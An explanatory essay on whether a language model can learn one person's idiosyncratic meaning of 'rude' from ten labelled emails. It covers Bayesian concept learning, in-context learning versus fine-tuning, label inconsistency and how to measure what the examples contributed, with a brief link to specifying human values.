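# Teaching an AI model one person's concept from a few examples, and what it shows about specifying values

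## What is being tested when a person teaches a model a word by example?

A language model learns what words ordinarily mean from its training text. Someone who uses a word differently can try to correct the model by labelling a few cases, then have it sort new ones. People already do this when they have models sort online comments under an organization's own definition of "toxic". Proposals to give AI systems human values by showing them examples of good conduct use the same procedure on a far larger scale. In both settings, a correct answer on a new case is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned it from the examples or may have given the same answer without them.

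Suppose Ana gets too much email, so she labels ten messages "rude" or "not rude" and gives them to a model that will sort the rest. She considers wasting the reader's time rude, but not swearing. Given the word "rude" but none of her labels, the model does nearly the reverse, flagging swearing and passing anything courteous. This is the model's default reading of the word. Four of Ana's ten messages show how it compares with hers.

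| Message | Ana's label | Default reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Got it, thanks. Tuesday works." | not rude | not rude |
| Four paragraphs about a misplaced comma, with the word "idiot" in two of them | rude | rude |
| "Where the hell is slide 4? Send the damn thing by noon." | not rude | rude |
| Six warm paragraphs that hope Ana is well, retell how a question came up, and ask in the last line whether Tuesday suits her | rude | not rude |

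The comma message is rude both to Ana and on the default reading, but for unrelated reasons. Ana minds the four paragraphs, while on the default reading the insult alone would make the message rude. So a matching label is weak evidence of a matching concept, where a concept is a way of sorting cases into those a word applies to and those it does not. Ana's concept of rudeness is idiosyncratic, meaning that it is one person's way of applying the word and departs from common usage.

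Ana's intent is how she would sort new messages after thinking it over. Her ten labels are meant to convey that intent, but they can't convey all of it. For example, she might forgive a six-paragraph message from a colleague whose father has just died, but if no such message is among the ten, her labels don't show how she would sort it.

The model's prior is whatever it favours, as a result of its earlier training, before it sees any of Ana's examples. The default reading is the part of the prior that anyone can observe by asking for labels with no examples in the prompt. The prior also includes how easily examples can change that reading. Two models might label every message in Ana's inbox identically at the start, but one might switch to her concept after three examples while the other never does.

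### Is the default reading realistic?

Ana disagrees with most people about swearing, though some share her view. Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder* reports a November 2024 survey of 9,609 US adults, in which 65 percent said that cursing out loud in public is rarely or never acceptable. Only 11 percent said it is always or usually acceptable, according to the full answers (Pew Research Center, 2025). Disapproval varied widely by age, from 38 percent of adults under 30 to 89 percent of those aged 65 and over. "Common usage" is therefore an average over groups that disagree. The questions were also about speech in public places, so the answers may not apply to email.

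Language models also apply the related word "toxic" too broadly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, counted how often eleven models flagged comments that human annotators had not marked as toxic. All eleven flagged these comments more often when they contained offensive terms. But about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive term, and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the bare sentence "Yes you are."

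Slurs are a stronger example, because members of the targeted group sometimes use them among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how models moderate these reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3, a model built to flag unsafe text, flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs at high rates, and it assigned much the same hazard categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses. A model like that would do badly with Ana's message about slide 4.

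None of this establishes how any particular model reads "rude" by default. The eleven models in the 2025 comparison are old by now, and the larger ones made fewer false accusations than smaller models from the same families. A newer model might well not label the slide 4 message rude. Anyone running Ana's test therefore has to record the model's labels before showing it any examples.

### Two ways to deliver the examples

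Ana can put her ten labelled messages into the prompt, above each new message she wants sorted. This is called in-context learning. The model adapts to the examples without changing its weights, the numbers set by training, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Or she can use fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the weights, so the effect persists without the examples in the prompt. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compare in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

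A model can learn different things from the same material depending on whether the material is in its prompt or used for fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities it would later have to identify, the name always came before the description. They then asked the model to pick the name that fitted a description. It was right nearly every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after plain fine-tuning on the same sentences.

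Ghosh and colleagues got a different ranking when they taught 18 open models artificial languages and checked whether each model gave higher probability to grammatical strings than to near misses. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language the model had been taught, and the two methods tied on related languages. The rankings probably differ partly because reversing a fact and recognising a grammar are different skills. The number of examples matters more to Ana than the ranking, because she has ten, and Lampinen and colleagues note that good generalisation from fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands.

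### Vague words and idiosyncratic ones

"Rude" is also a vague word, and vagueness is easy to confuse with idiosyncrasy. A vague word has unclear borders. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, uses "tall" as the standard example. There is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall, and the chance that people will call a man tall rises smoothly with his height. An idiosyncratic word has its borders in an unusual place, but they may be sharp. If Ana counted a message as rude exactly when it was over 200 words, her concept would be odd but hardly vague.

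People can differ over a word by applying different criteria, or by applying the same criterion with a different cut-off. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, illustrate this with sports. One person denies that hiking is a sport because sports are competitive. Two others both think that a sport takes effort, and still disagree about whether hiking takes enough of it. To separate the two kinds of difference in the judgements of 1,868 adults, they used a model in which each item has a position β on a scale, showing how well it meets the criteria, and each person has a threshold θ. The probability that the person applies the word to the item is

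Pr(yes) = e^(β − θ) / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

The probability of a yes is one half when β = θ, and it rises as the item moves past the threshold. A lenient person has a low θ and says yes to more items. Two groups with different criteria place the items differently. Older and younger adults differed in both their thresholds and their placement of the items, with older adults using lower thresholds.

On the default reading, the slide 4 message is higher on the scale of rudeness than the six warm paragraphs. In the formula, lowering θ makes both messages more likely to count as rude, and raising it makes both less likely, but no value of θ makes the warm paragraphs the more likely of the two. Telling the model to be stricter or more relaxed would therefore never produce Ana's labels. The model has to learn different criteria that rank the warm paragraphs as ruder than the slide 4 message.

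Ana's concept may also be vague. She may have no settled view on how many paragraphs are too many, and her judgments may be inconsistent. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had sixty students judge the same 132 pairs of items and categories (chess and sports, for instance) in two sessions. The students often contradicted their earlier answers, and the researchers traced several of the contradictions to a change of criteria between sessions. A fair test of the model should therefore use messages Ana is sure about, because otherwise her inconsistency will look like the model's failure to learn.

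### Why a private concept is the sharper test

If Ana used "rude" the way most people do, the model would learn little from her ten examples and could score well on new messages without using them. Something similar happens in practice. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, ran nine models on five datasets of comments that people had labelled as toxic, hateful or offensive. With only the name of the task in the prompt, the models averaged 80.3 percent accuracy. Adding four labelled examples raised that to 81.5 percent. The examples added 1.2 percentage points, but someone who saw only the second figure might think they had taught the models the concept.

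Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation came to each dataset's official definition. Models whose explanations were closer did better on that dataset, both with four examples in the prompt (a correlation of 0.62) and without examples (0.41), after allowing for differences between datasets. The examples had not removed the differences in how the models initially understood toxicity. This evidence is correlational, and the labels themselves are an uncertain standard, since one definition borrowed from another dataset gave slightly higher accuracy on average than the datasets' own. With a private concept, however, at least one person can say what the right label is.

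Suppose Ana tries the model on 100 fresh messages and the default reading matches her view on 85 of them, which is plausible if most of her mail is short and civil. A model that gave the default reading regardless of her labels would score 85 percent. Only the other 15 messages can show that her labels moved the model towards her concept, because on each of them the model's answer must match either her view or the default, but not both. These messages are called diagnostic cases, and they are also the basis for measuring how much the examples contributed.

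*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models simple questions about pictures, such as how many legs an animal has. A model can answer correctly about an ordinary peacock without counting its legs, because it can recognise the bird and recall that peacocks have two. If the picture is altered to show three legs, the model has to look at the picture to answer correctly. For the largest model, sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones, where accuracy was already near its maximum. A study that used only ordinary pictures would have concluded that the examples hardly mattered.

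Ordinary cases are still useful because they reveal overcorrection. On the leg-counting questions, the same model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on normal ones. The equivalent for Ana would be a model that learned to flag long messages and then also began flagging "Got it, thanks".

Another way to keep a model from relying on what it already learned is to invent the material. Lampinen and colleagues used sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and Ghosh and colleagues built their languages from artificial grammars, so that earlier training could not supply the answers. This is a good way to study learning without the influence of a prior. Ana's examples instead conflict with the prior, so her test measures whether ten labels can outweigh a meaning that the model has seen very many times. The test is severe, and a poor result would not show that models serve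 most users badly. For someone who uses "rude" in the ordinary way, the prior helps, and ten examples may be more than enough.

### Why this bears on human values

Value specification means conveying to an AI system what it should aim at or respect. Nobody has managed to do this by writing everything down. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Research reviewed in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also finds that people have trouble stating their values apart from concrete examples. The obvious alternative is to show the system examples. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats learning value specifications from demonstrations, or samples of the desired behaviour, as an important line of research,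 and in 2018 Charlie Steiner asked whether few-shot learning, which uses only a handful of examples, could teach a machine right from wrong. Words like "fair" and "harmful" come with a prior, just as "rude" does. If a system behaves well in ordinary situations after seeing examples of fairness, it may have learned what its teachers meant, or it may be following a default reading that happens to match their view in those situations. The two would lead to different behaviour in unusual situations, where mistakes may also be hardest to spot. The forum post *Value generalisation 2* argues that neither formal definitions nor training data determine values across all environments, and that values, unlike predictions about the physical world, have no ground truth to test them against. With "rude", Ana can at least read a message the model has sorted and say whether she agrees.

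## How can a few examples single out one concept among so many?

Ana's labels fit her concept of rudeness, but they also fit others. All four messages in the table get the same labels under "wastes the reader's time" as under "runs to more than two paragraphs." An eight-paragraph contract summary that Ana had asked for would get different labels. She could add that message to her examples to rule out the concept based on length, but other concepts would still fit. Any finite set of examples fits countless concepts that disagree on other cases, which philosophers call underdetermination.

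Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the mid-twentieth century with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date.

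The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject the word, because "green" can also be defined using a date. Suppose a community uses "grue" and also "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Its members could define "green" as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen", and our word would look contrived to them. Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer words with a longer record of use in past predictions. This is a problem for Ana, because the usual sense of "rude" has a longer record than hers.

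Even when someone points at an example, a listener can interpret the word in several ways. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points at one of these points at all of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein had noted that if someone points at two nuts and says that this is called "two", the listener may think "two" is the name of that particular pair.

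Research on word learning deals with a milder version of Quine's problem, called referential uncertainty. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a test around it in *MEWL*. One picture comes with the phrase "cyan cube dax red sphere", and "dax" could mean either "to the left of" or "in front of". In a second picture, the first object is to the left of the other but behind it, so "dax" must mean "to the left of". Two pictures are enough because the test has just four spatial relations to choose from, whereas Quine's linguist has no fixed list of possible meanings.

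### Ten labels carry at most ten bits

A yes/no label carries at most one bit of information. Ten labels on ten fixed cases have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, so they can single out one concept from at most 1,024 equally likely ones.

Every way of sorting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 into "yes" and "no" is a concept, so there are 2^100 concepts, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Labelling ten of the numbers leaves 2^90 concepts. For any number without a label, exactly half of the remaining concepts include it. A learner that treated every sorting as equally likely would therefore be guessing on each new number, even the last one after 99 labels. To infer anything about new cases, a learner must favour some concepts over others from the start, and this initial weighting is called its prior.

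### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayes' rule describes how a prior and a set of examples combine. For a concept h and examples X,

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the concepts the learner considers. P(h) is the prior probability of the concept. P(X | h) is the likelihood, or the probability of getting these examples if h is the right concept. To judge a new case, the learner adds up the probabilities P(h | X) of all the concepts that include it. With only two concepts to compare, the rule is simpler: multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

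In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested this account of learning with a number game. Eight people saw one or more numbers that a simple computer program accepted, then rated how likely the program was to accept 30 others. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave powers of two ratings near 1 and other numbers ratings near 0. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave high ratings to numbers within that range or up to two or three beyond it.

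Nobody settled on "even numbers" after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, although all four are even. Tenenbaum's explanation is that people treat the examples as random draws from the concept. The chance of drawing 16 is 1/6 from the six powers of two between 2 and 64, but only 1/50 from the 50 even numbers up to 100. For n independent draws from a concept with |h| members, the likelihood is (1/|h|)^n, so each example that fits both concepts increases the smaller one's advantage. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

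Suppose a learner starts out thinking "even numbers" is 100 times as likely as "powers of two". (These odds are only for illustration, as Tenenbaum's model gives the two the same prior.) The prior sets only the starting odds, and each power of two the learner sees then multiplies the odds for "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3. After one example, 16, "even numbers" still leads by 12 to 1. After two, its lead falls to 1.4 to 1. After three, "powers of two" leads by almost 6 to 1, and after all four it leads by about 48 to 1.

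The size principle would go wrong without a prior. The smallest concept that fits the four examples is the set {2, 8, 16, 64} itself, and its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". A learner guided by size alone would conclude that the program accepts only the numbers it has already seen. Tenenbaum's model avoids this because it is limited to 5,083 concepts, made up of familiar mathematical properties and unbroken ranges of numbers. Choosing one of 5,083 equally likely concepts takes about 12 bits, compared with 100 bits for choosing among all possible sortings, so most of the narrowing happens before the first example appears.

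The model's predictions fitted people's ratings well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.74 without the size principle. The sample was only eight people and the model had two adjustable parameters, but a word-learning experiment gave a similar result. When people saw three dalmatians labelled "blickets", they took the word to mean dalmatians, although it could also have meant dogs or animals.

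### How the examples were chosen

The reversal from "even numbers" to "powers of two" depends on the assumption that the examples are drawn from inside the concept, which researchers call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks numbers without regard to the concept and then finds out how the program labels them. Suppose the numbers picked are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and all get a "yes". Both concepts predict four yeses, so the likelihoods are equal and the odds stay at 100 to 1 for "even numbers". Labels on the other two powers of two would not change the odds either. A single label on 10 would rule out one of the concepts, because 10 is even but not a power of two.

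The information in Ana's labels can depend on how she picked the messages. If she labelled the last ten to arrive, only the diagnostic cases among them count against the default reading. But if she searched her inbox for messages that struck her as rude and found five long ones, none with a swear word, the absence of swearing is also evidence about her concept, because it would be a surprising coincidence if swearing made a message rude. A model that mistakes one procedure for the other will infer too much or too little from the same labels.

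Ana might instead choose messages that she thinks will get her meaning across. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled this with a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Here d is the set of examples. The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner interprets them assuming the teacher chose them that way. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. When α is zero, the teacher chooses at random among all examples that fit the concept. Each equation depends on the other, so solving them means alternating between the two until the results stop changing.

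In the number game, a helpful teacher who meant "even numbers" would avoid showing four powers of two, because they would mislead the learner. If the learner knows this, the four examples become much stronger evidence for "powers of two". With α = 1, a single round of this reasoning raises the odds from 48 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1, and further rounds bring them closer to certainty. The reasoning makes little difference after one example.

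| What the learner assumes | Odds after 16 | Odds after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws from the concept | 12 to 1 for "even numbers" | 48 to 1 for "powers of two" |
| Numbers picked without regard to the concept, then labelled | 100 to 1 for "even numbers" | 100 to 1 for "even numbers" |
| Choices of a helpful teacher (one round of reasoning) | 11 to 1 for "even numbers" | about 2,400 to 1 for "powers of two" |

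People seem to teach and learn roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about a hidden rectangle. Students acting as teachers marked points inside or outside the rectangle to show a learner where it was. They mostly put the inside points in the corners and the outside points just beyond the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the inside points at the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

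### How much people learn from very few examples

Even helpful examples can fit many concepts besides the intended one. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people each made necklaces of ten beads in two colours. Each necklace had to teach three short patterns of beads. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0001100011 and 0000000111 both contain all three patterns, but the first also fits 46 wrong sets of patterns, while the second fits only 13.

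Another 295 people then tried to work out the three patterns from a single necklace, and on average they found about one. A simulated Bayesian learner did only slightly better, so most of the difficulty came from the examples, not the learners. People did best with necklaces made by other people, and worse with those from the model of a helpful teacher. The human teachers tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, apparently expecting learners to read them in that order. A teacher and a learner who share such habits can get more out of one example, but Ana can't be sure which habits she shares with a language model.

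Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues, in *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, tried to teach people eight made-up words from pictures of four aliens. Each word stood for a feature, such as a dashed left antenna. The eight features can combine into 256 different aliens. Four pictures allow 2^4 = 16 patterns of yes and no, but a learner who doesn't know which version of a feature a word refers to can't tell a pattern from its opposite. That leaves eight usable patterns, one for each word.

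People who studied the words one at a time got 65 percent of them right on average. They then labelled 40 percent of new aliens correctly on all eight features, compared with 20 percent for people who had skipped that stage. The title suggests a stronger result than these averages show. The result is consistent with the bits argument, because each word came with four yes/no labels and people's expectation that a word would pick out something simple and visible supplied the remaining information. One word, "yolm", applied to all four aliens, so the labels were also consistent with it meaning "alien", but 23 of the 48 learners still worked out which feature it referred to.

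### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Training on text may lead a language model to behave as if it were applying Bayes' rule to the examples in its prompt, even though nobody programs it to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one kind of content. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the model can use the same skill to infer that Marie Curie's name should be followed by her nationality.

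In their theory, the model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

Xie and colleagues proved that as examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to that of the right one. They define a concept as a hidden pattern that generates a whole document, which is broader than a way of sorting cases, but the same reasoning applies. The proof requires each example to provide more evidence about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format takes away.

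*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of inference "amortized", meaning that the model learns the computationally demanding procedure once, in pretraining, and reuses it on each prompt. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, followed the ideal Bayesian error curve almost exactly in a small artificial setting. However, the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' own small transformer varied by 10 to 40 percent with the order of the same four examples, which would not matter to an ideal learner judging independent labels.

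If a model sorted Ana's messages in a Bayesian way, her success would depend on how many of her labels were diagnostic. Suppose the model assumes that one label in ten is a mistake, and that Ana picked her messages without regard to her concept. Each diagnostic label then multiplies the odds for her concept by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the other labels leave the odds unchanged. If the default reading started out a million times as likely as her concept, it would still be narrowly ahead after six diagnostic labels and would fall behind at the seventh. We would need experiments to find out whether real models update at anything like this rate when labels contradict the usual meaning of a familiar word.

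Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give an example of uninformative labels. The pairs "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fit only "largest city". They also asked models to name the sport associated with a country. The larger of two Qwen3 models was right 20 percent of the time when given eight examples that fitted several possible rules, and 60 percent when the eight examples pointed to a single rule.

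### Concepts outside the prior

Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the right concept has a prior probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a concept outside the prior's support, meaning one that starts at zero, stays at zero whatever the examples are. Xie and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial documents generated from five concepts, and it failed to learn five new ones from examples in its prompt.

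Tong and colleagues distinguish an unfamiliar task from a familiar task under an unfamiliar name. A speaker of Indian English may use "revert" to mean "reply", but a model trained on a lot of code may associate the word with undoing a change. The model can already draft a reply, so the examples only have to overcome the misleading word. In the theory, a word used consistently adds a fixed handicap, while the evidence keeps growing as examples are added. If the wording varies between examples, the handicap can grow too.

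Tong and colleagues tried this on a Qwen3 model by writing additions with a multiplication sign. The model's confidence in the correct digits jumped around at first but became steadier as the examples increased towards 50. When the sign varied between examples, the jumps continued. Nobody can check whether a large model gives a particular use of a symbol a prior of exactly zero, and they do not claim that theirs did.

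Ana's problem looks like the "revert" case. Any current language model's training data includes many complaints about emails that waste people's time, so the concept is familiar and only the name "rude" is unusual for it. A concept that no text had ever expressed would be harder to teach. For such concepts, Tong and colleagues suggest breaking the task into familiar steps, since each step can have a prior above zero even if the whole does not. But errors add up across the steps, so one bad step can spoil the result. In their test with long additions, a plan that included steps the model couldn't do reliably worked worse than asking for the answer directly.

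The support can also be wider than the list of things a model saw in training. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained one-layer transformers on artificial documents, each a random string of words from one topic. A topic was just a set of word frequencies. With 32 topics in training, the network did worse on a new topic than if it had given all 64 words in its vocabulary equal probability. With 8,192 topics, it came close to the best possible performance on new ones. It had learned a general method, which estimates the probability of each word as

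(C + 1) / (t + K),

where C is how often the word has appeared so far in the document, t is the number of words read and K is the size of the vocabulary. This is also Bayesian inference, but with a prior that covers every possible topic. So the failure that Xie and colleagues found may partly reflect training on only five concepts.

But the network lost this general method once the number of words in its training documents was well above the number of topics times the vocabulary size. It then specialised in its training topics and got worse at new ones. It is unclear whether large language models narrow in the same way. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a network trained only on synthetic sequences could infer some of the structure of natural language from the text in its context, which suggests how broad a prior can be.

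Even if a model's prior includes the right concept, the model must also be able to apply what it infers. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models had trouble using new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal activity encoded those meanings. The strongest closed reasoning models in the study could not reliably use new patterns either.

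## What counts as the person's intent, and how is its share measured?

Testing whether a model has learned Ana's concept requires comparing its answers with a record of how she would sort the same messages. Her own labels are the obvious record, though people apply words less consistently than they tend to assume, and labelling can change what a person means by a word.

### People differ over ordinary words without noticing

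Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half of them judged animals and half judged US politicians. Each person answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, but two people agreed only 50 percent of the time on average. The 50 percent figure is hard to interpret because agreement on some words fell as low as 33 percent, which is less than random guessing would produce. The researchers' clustering analysis is firmer evidence because it allowed for people's inconsistency. Among the hundred or so people who judged each animal or politician, they still found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician.

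Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. If Ana is like them, she assumes that most people find long emails rude, and she may not think to include the examples that show how her concept differs from other people's.

Similarity judgments are only an indirect sign of how people apply a word. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, ran a study closer to Ana's task. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. Each marked a use "annoying" if it annoyed them for any reason, so each applied a private standard. Of the 989 uses that both could read, one researcher found 91 annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both.

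The two researchers still agreed 88 percent of the time on whether to call a use "annoying", because both found most uses acceptable. But someone who never called anything annoying would have agreed with the first researcher on 91 percent of the same uses, and so would have seemed to understand that researcher's concept better than the second researcher did.

### Labelling changes the concept

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* for changes in a person's concept during labelling. In one of their experiments, described in Amershi's *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7 percent of the time on average. The change was statistically significant for six of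 the nine, which suggests a shift in one direction and not just random slips.

In the study reported in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded the output of a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, and later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The paper calls these changes "criteria drift".

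A person's threshold can also drift. One of the two labellers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase with practice. In the main set, that labeller found 11.5 percent of uses in 2026 papers annoying, compared with 17.9 percent in a later set. The two sets contained different passages, so the increase may not all be due to drift.

### Which of Ana's judgments should count?

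The easiest target is Ana's first label on each message, but first labels include slips, and the early ones may reflect a concept she has since revised. Labelling everything twice would catch many of the slips but not all, because she might remember her earlier answer or repeat it to be consistent. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed fine, to match earlier grades.

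Ana's considered judgment is closest to her intent. Kulesza and colleagues developed a labelling method that helps people reach that kind of judgment. People group similar items within each category, name the groups, and move or split them when they change their minds. They revised more of their labels this way than with ordinary labelling, and labelled more consistently. Ana could group all the messages from bereaved colleagues and decide about them together. She could also write her concept down and check whether someone else can reconstruct her labels from the description.

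Ana should settle her labels before she sees any of the model's answers. The practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* reinterpreted their criteria partly to fit the model's output. If Ana did the same, the model's score would rise because she had changed her labels to match its answers. She should also recheck her ten examples at the end. Otherwise the examples might teach the concept she started with while the test measures the one she finished with, and the difference would be counted as the model's error.

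She should leave out any message that she still can't decide about after reflection.

### How a model can score 84 percent and learn little

Suppose Ana has settled on labels for a new batch of 100 messages. The model's default reading, which serves as the baseline, matches her labels on 80 of them and leaves the other 20 as diagnostic cases. The model then sorts the same 100 messages with her ten examples in the prompt.

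| | 80 messages where Ana and the default agree | 20 diagnostic cases | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without examples | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Correct with Ana's ten examples | 78 | 6 | 84 |

The model now scores 84 percent overall, but only 30 percent on the 20 diagnostic messages, where the teaching matters. It repeats the default answer on 14 of them, which shows the influence of its prior. The overall improvement from 80 to 84 percent is also misleading, because it combines six messages the model newly gets right with two it newly gets wrong.

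With the examples, the model got 6 of the 20 diagnostic messages right. That 30 percent is worse than a coin flip would do, but without the examples the model got none of them right. If the examples had only made the model change 30 percent of its answers at random, it would also have gotten about 6 of these messages right, but it would have gotten about 24 of the other 80 wrong. It got only 2 of those wrong, so its changes were concentrated where Ana differs from the default.

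Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. With 6 correct out of 20, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 52 percent. Ana could search her inbox for more messages that she and the default would sort differently, but the test set would no longer resemble her mail. She would need to report the two columns separately, because an overall score would depend on how many of these messages she had added.

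### Did her labels make the difference?

Besides the labels, the ten examples show the model what Ana's mail looks like, what form the answer should take and roughly how much of her mail she finds rude. To separate these effects, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the ten messages, which keeps the messages and the number of each label the same. If the model still gets 4 of the 20 diagnostic cases right, on average over many shuffles, then only 2 of the 6 it got right with her real labels depended on which label went with which message. The comparison is imperfect because shuffled labels may look incoherent and make the model behave oddly in ways that Ana's real labels would not.

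Another check is to swap in a different person's examples. Suppose Ben thinks a message is rude if it has no greeting, and he labels the same ten messages as Ana. The model sorts new messages twice, once with her labels in the prompt and once with his, and the researcher scores only the messages that Ana and Ben would sort differently. A model that ignored the labels would give the same answer both times, so on each message it would be right for one person and wrong for the other. Its average score across the two would be exactly 50 percent, whatever its default reading, and anything above that must come from the examples. The test can't show whether the model learned something the two have in common, such as not minding swearing.

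Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how well a rater's preferences could be predicted after replacing that rater's scores with other people's. They used the MultiPref dataset, in which people scored pairs of responses on several criteria and also said which response they preferred overall. The researchers predicted the overall preference with a fixed rule, under which a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across the same 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted the rater's preference 0.6 percent of the time when applied to the rater's own scores, and 28.8 percent of the time when applied to the average of other raters' scores for the same pair. Scores from a single other rater gave a gap of about the same size, so averaging was not the cause.

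Everyone in this comparison had the same list of criteria and the same rule for combining them, yet using other people's judgments on those criteria got more than a quarter of the preferences wrong. The 0.6 percent may be too low, though, because each rater gave both the scores and the overall preference and may have made them match.

### Ana's own consistency as a ceiling

If Ana contradicts herself on some messages, no model can match all her labels. Researchers can estimate this limit by asking her to label the same messages again later, but few do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They also ran a small experiment with 50 difficult texts, on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people labelled the texts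 as offensive or not, then did so again two weeks later.

| Source | What people judged | Time between judgments | Same answer both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marti and colleagues | Which animal or politician is more similar to another | Same session | 88% |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Whether a use of a phrase is annoying | Later in the same batch | 76% and 84% |
| Amershi | Labels for 200 pages | Four weeks | 81.7% |
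| Abercrombie and colleagues | Whether a text is offensive | Two weeks | 74.4% |

The best possible score is somewhat higher than these percentages. Suppose Ana has a settled view of every message but slips with probability e each time she labels one. Her two labels agree if she slips both times or neither time, so her retest agreement is

r = (1 − e)² + e².

A model that knew her settled view perfectly would match a single one of her labels with probability 1 − e. Solving for this gives

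best possible score = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

With a retest agreement of 74.4 percent, the best possible score is about 85 percent, assuming that her slips are independent and equally likely on every message and that her concept doesn't change between sessions.

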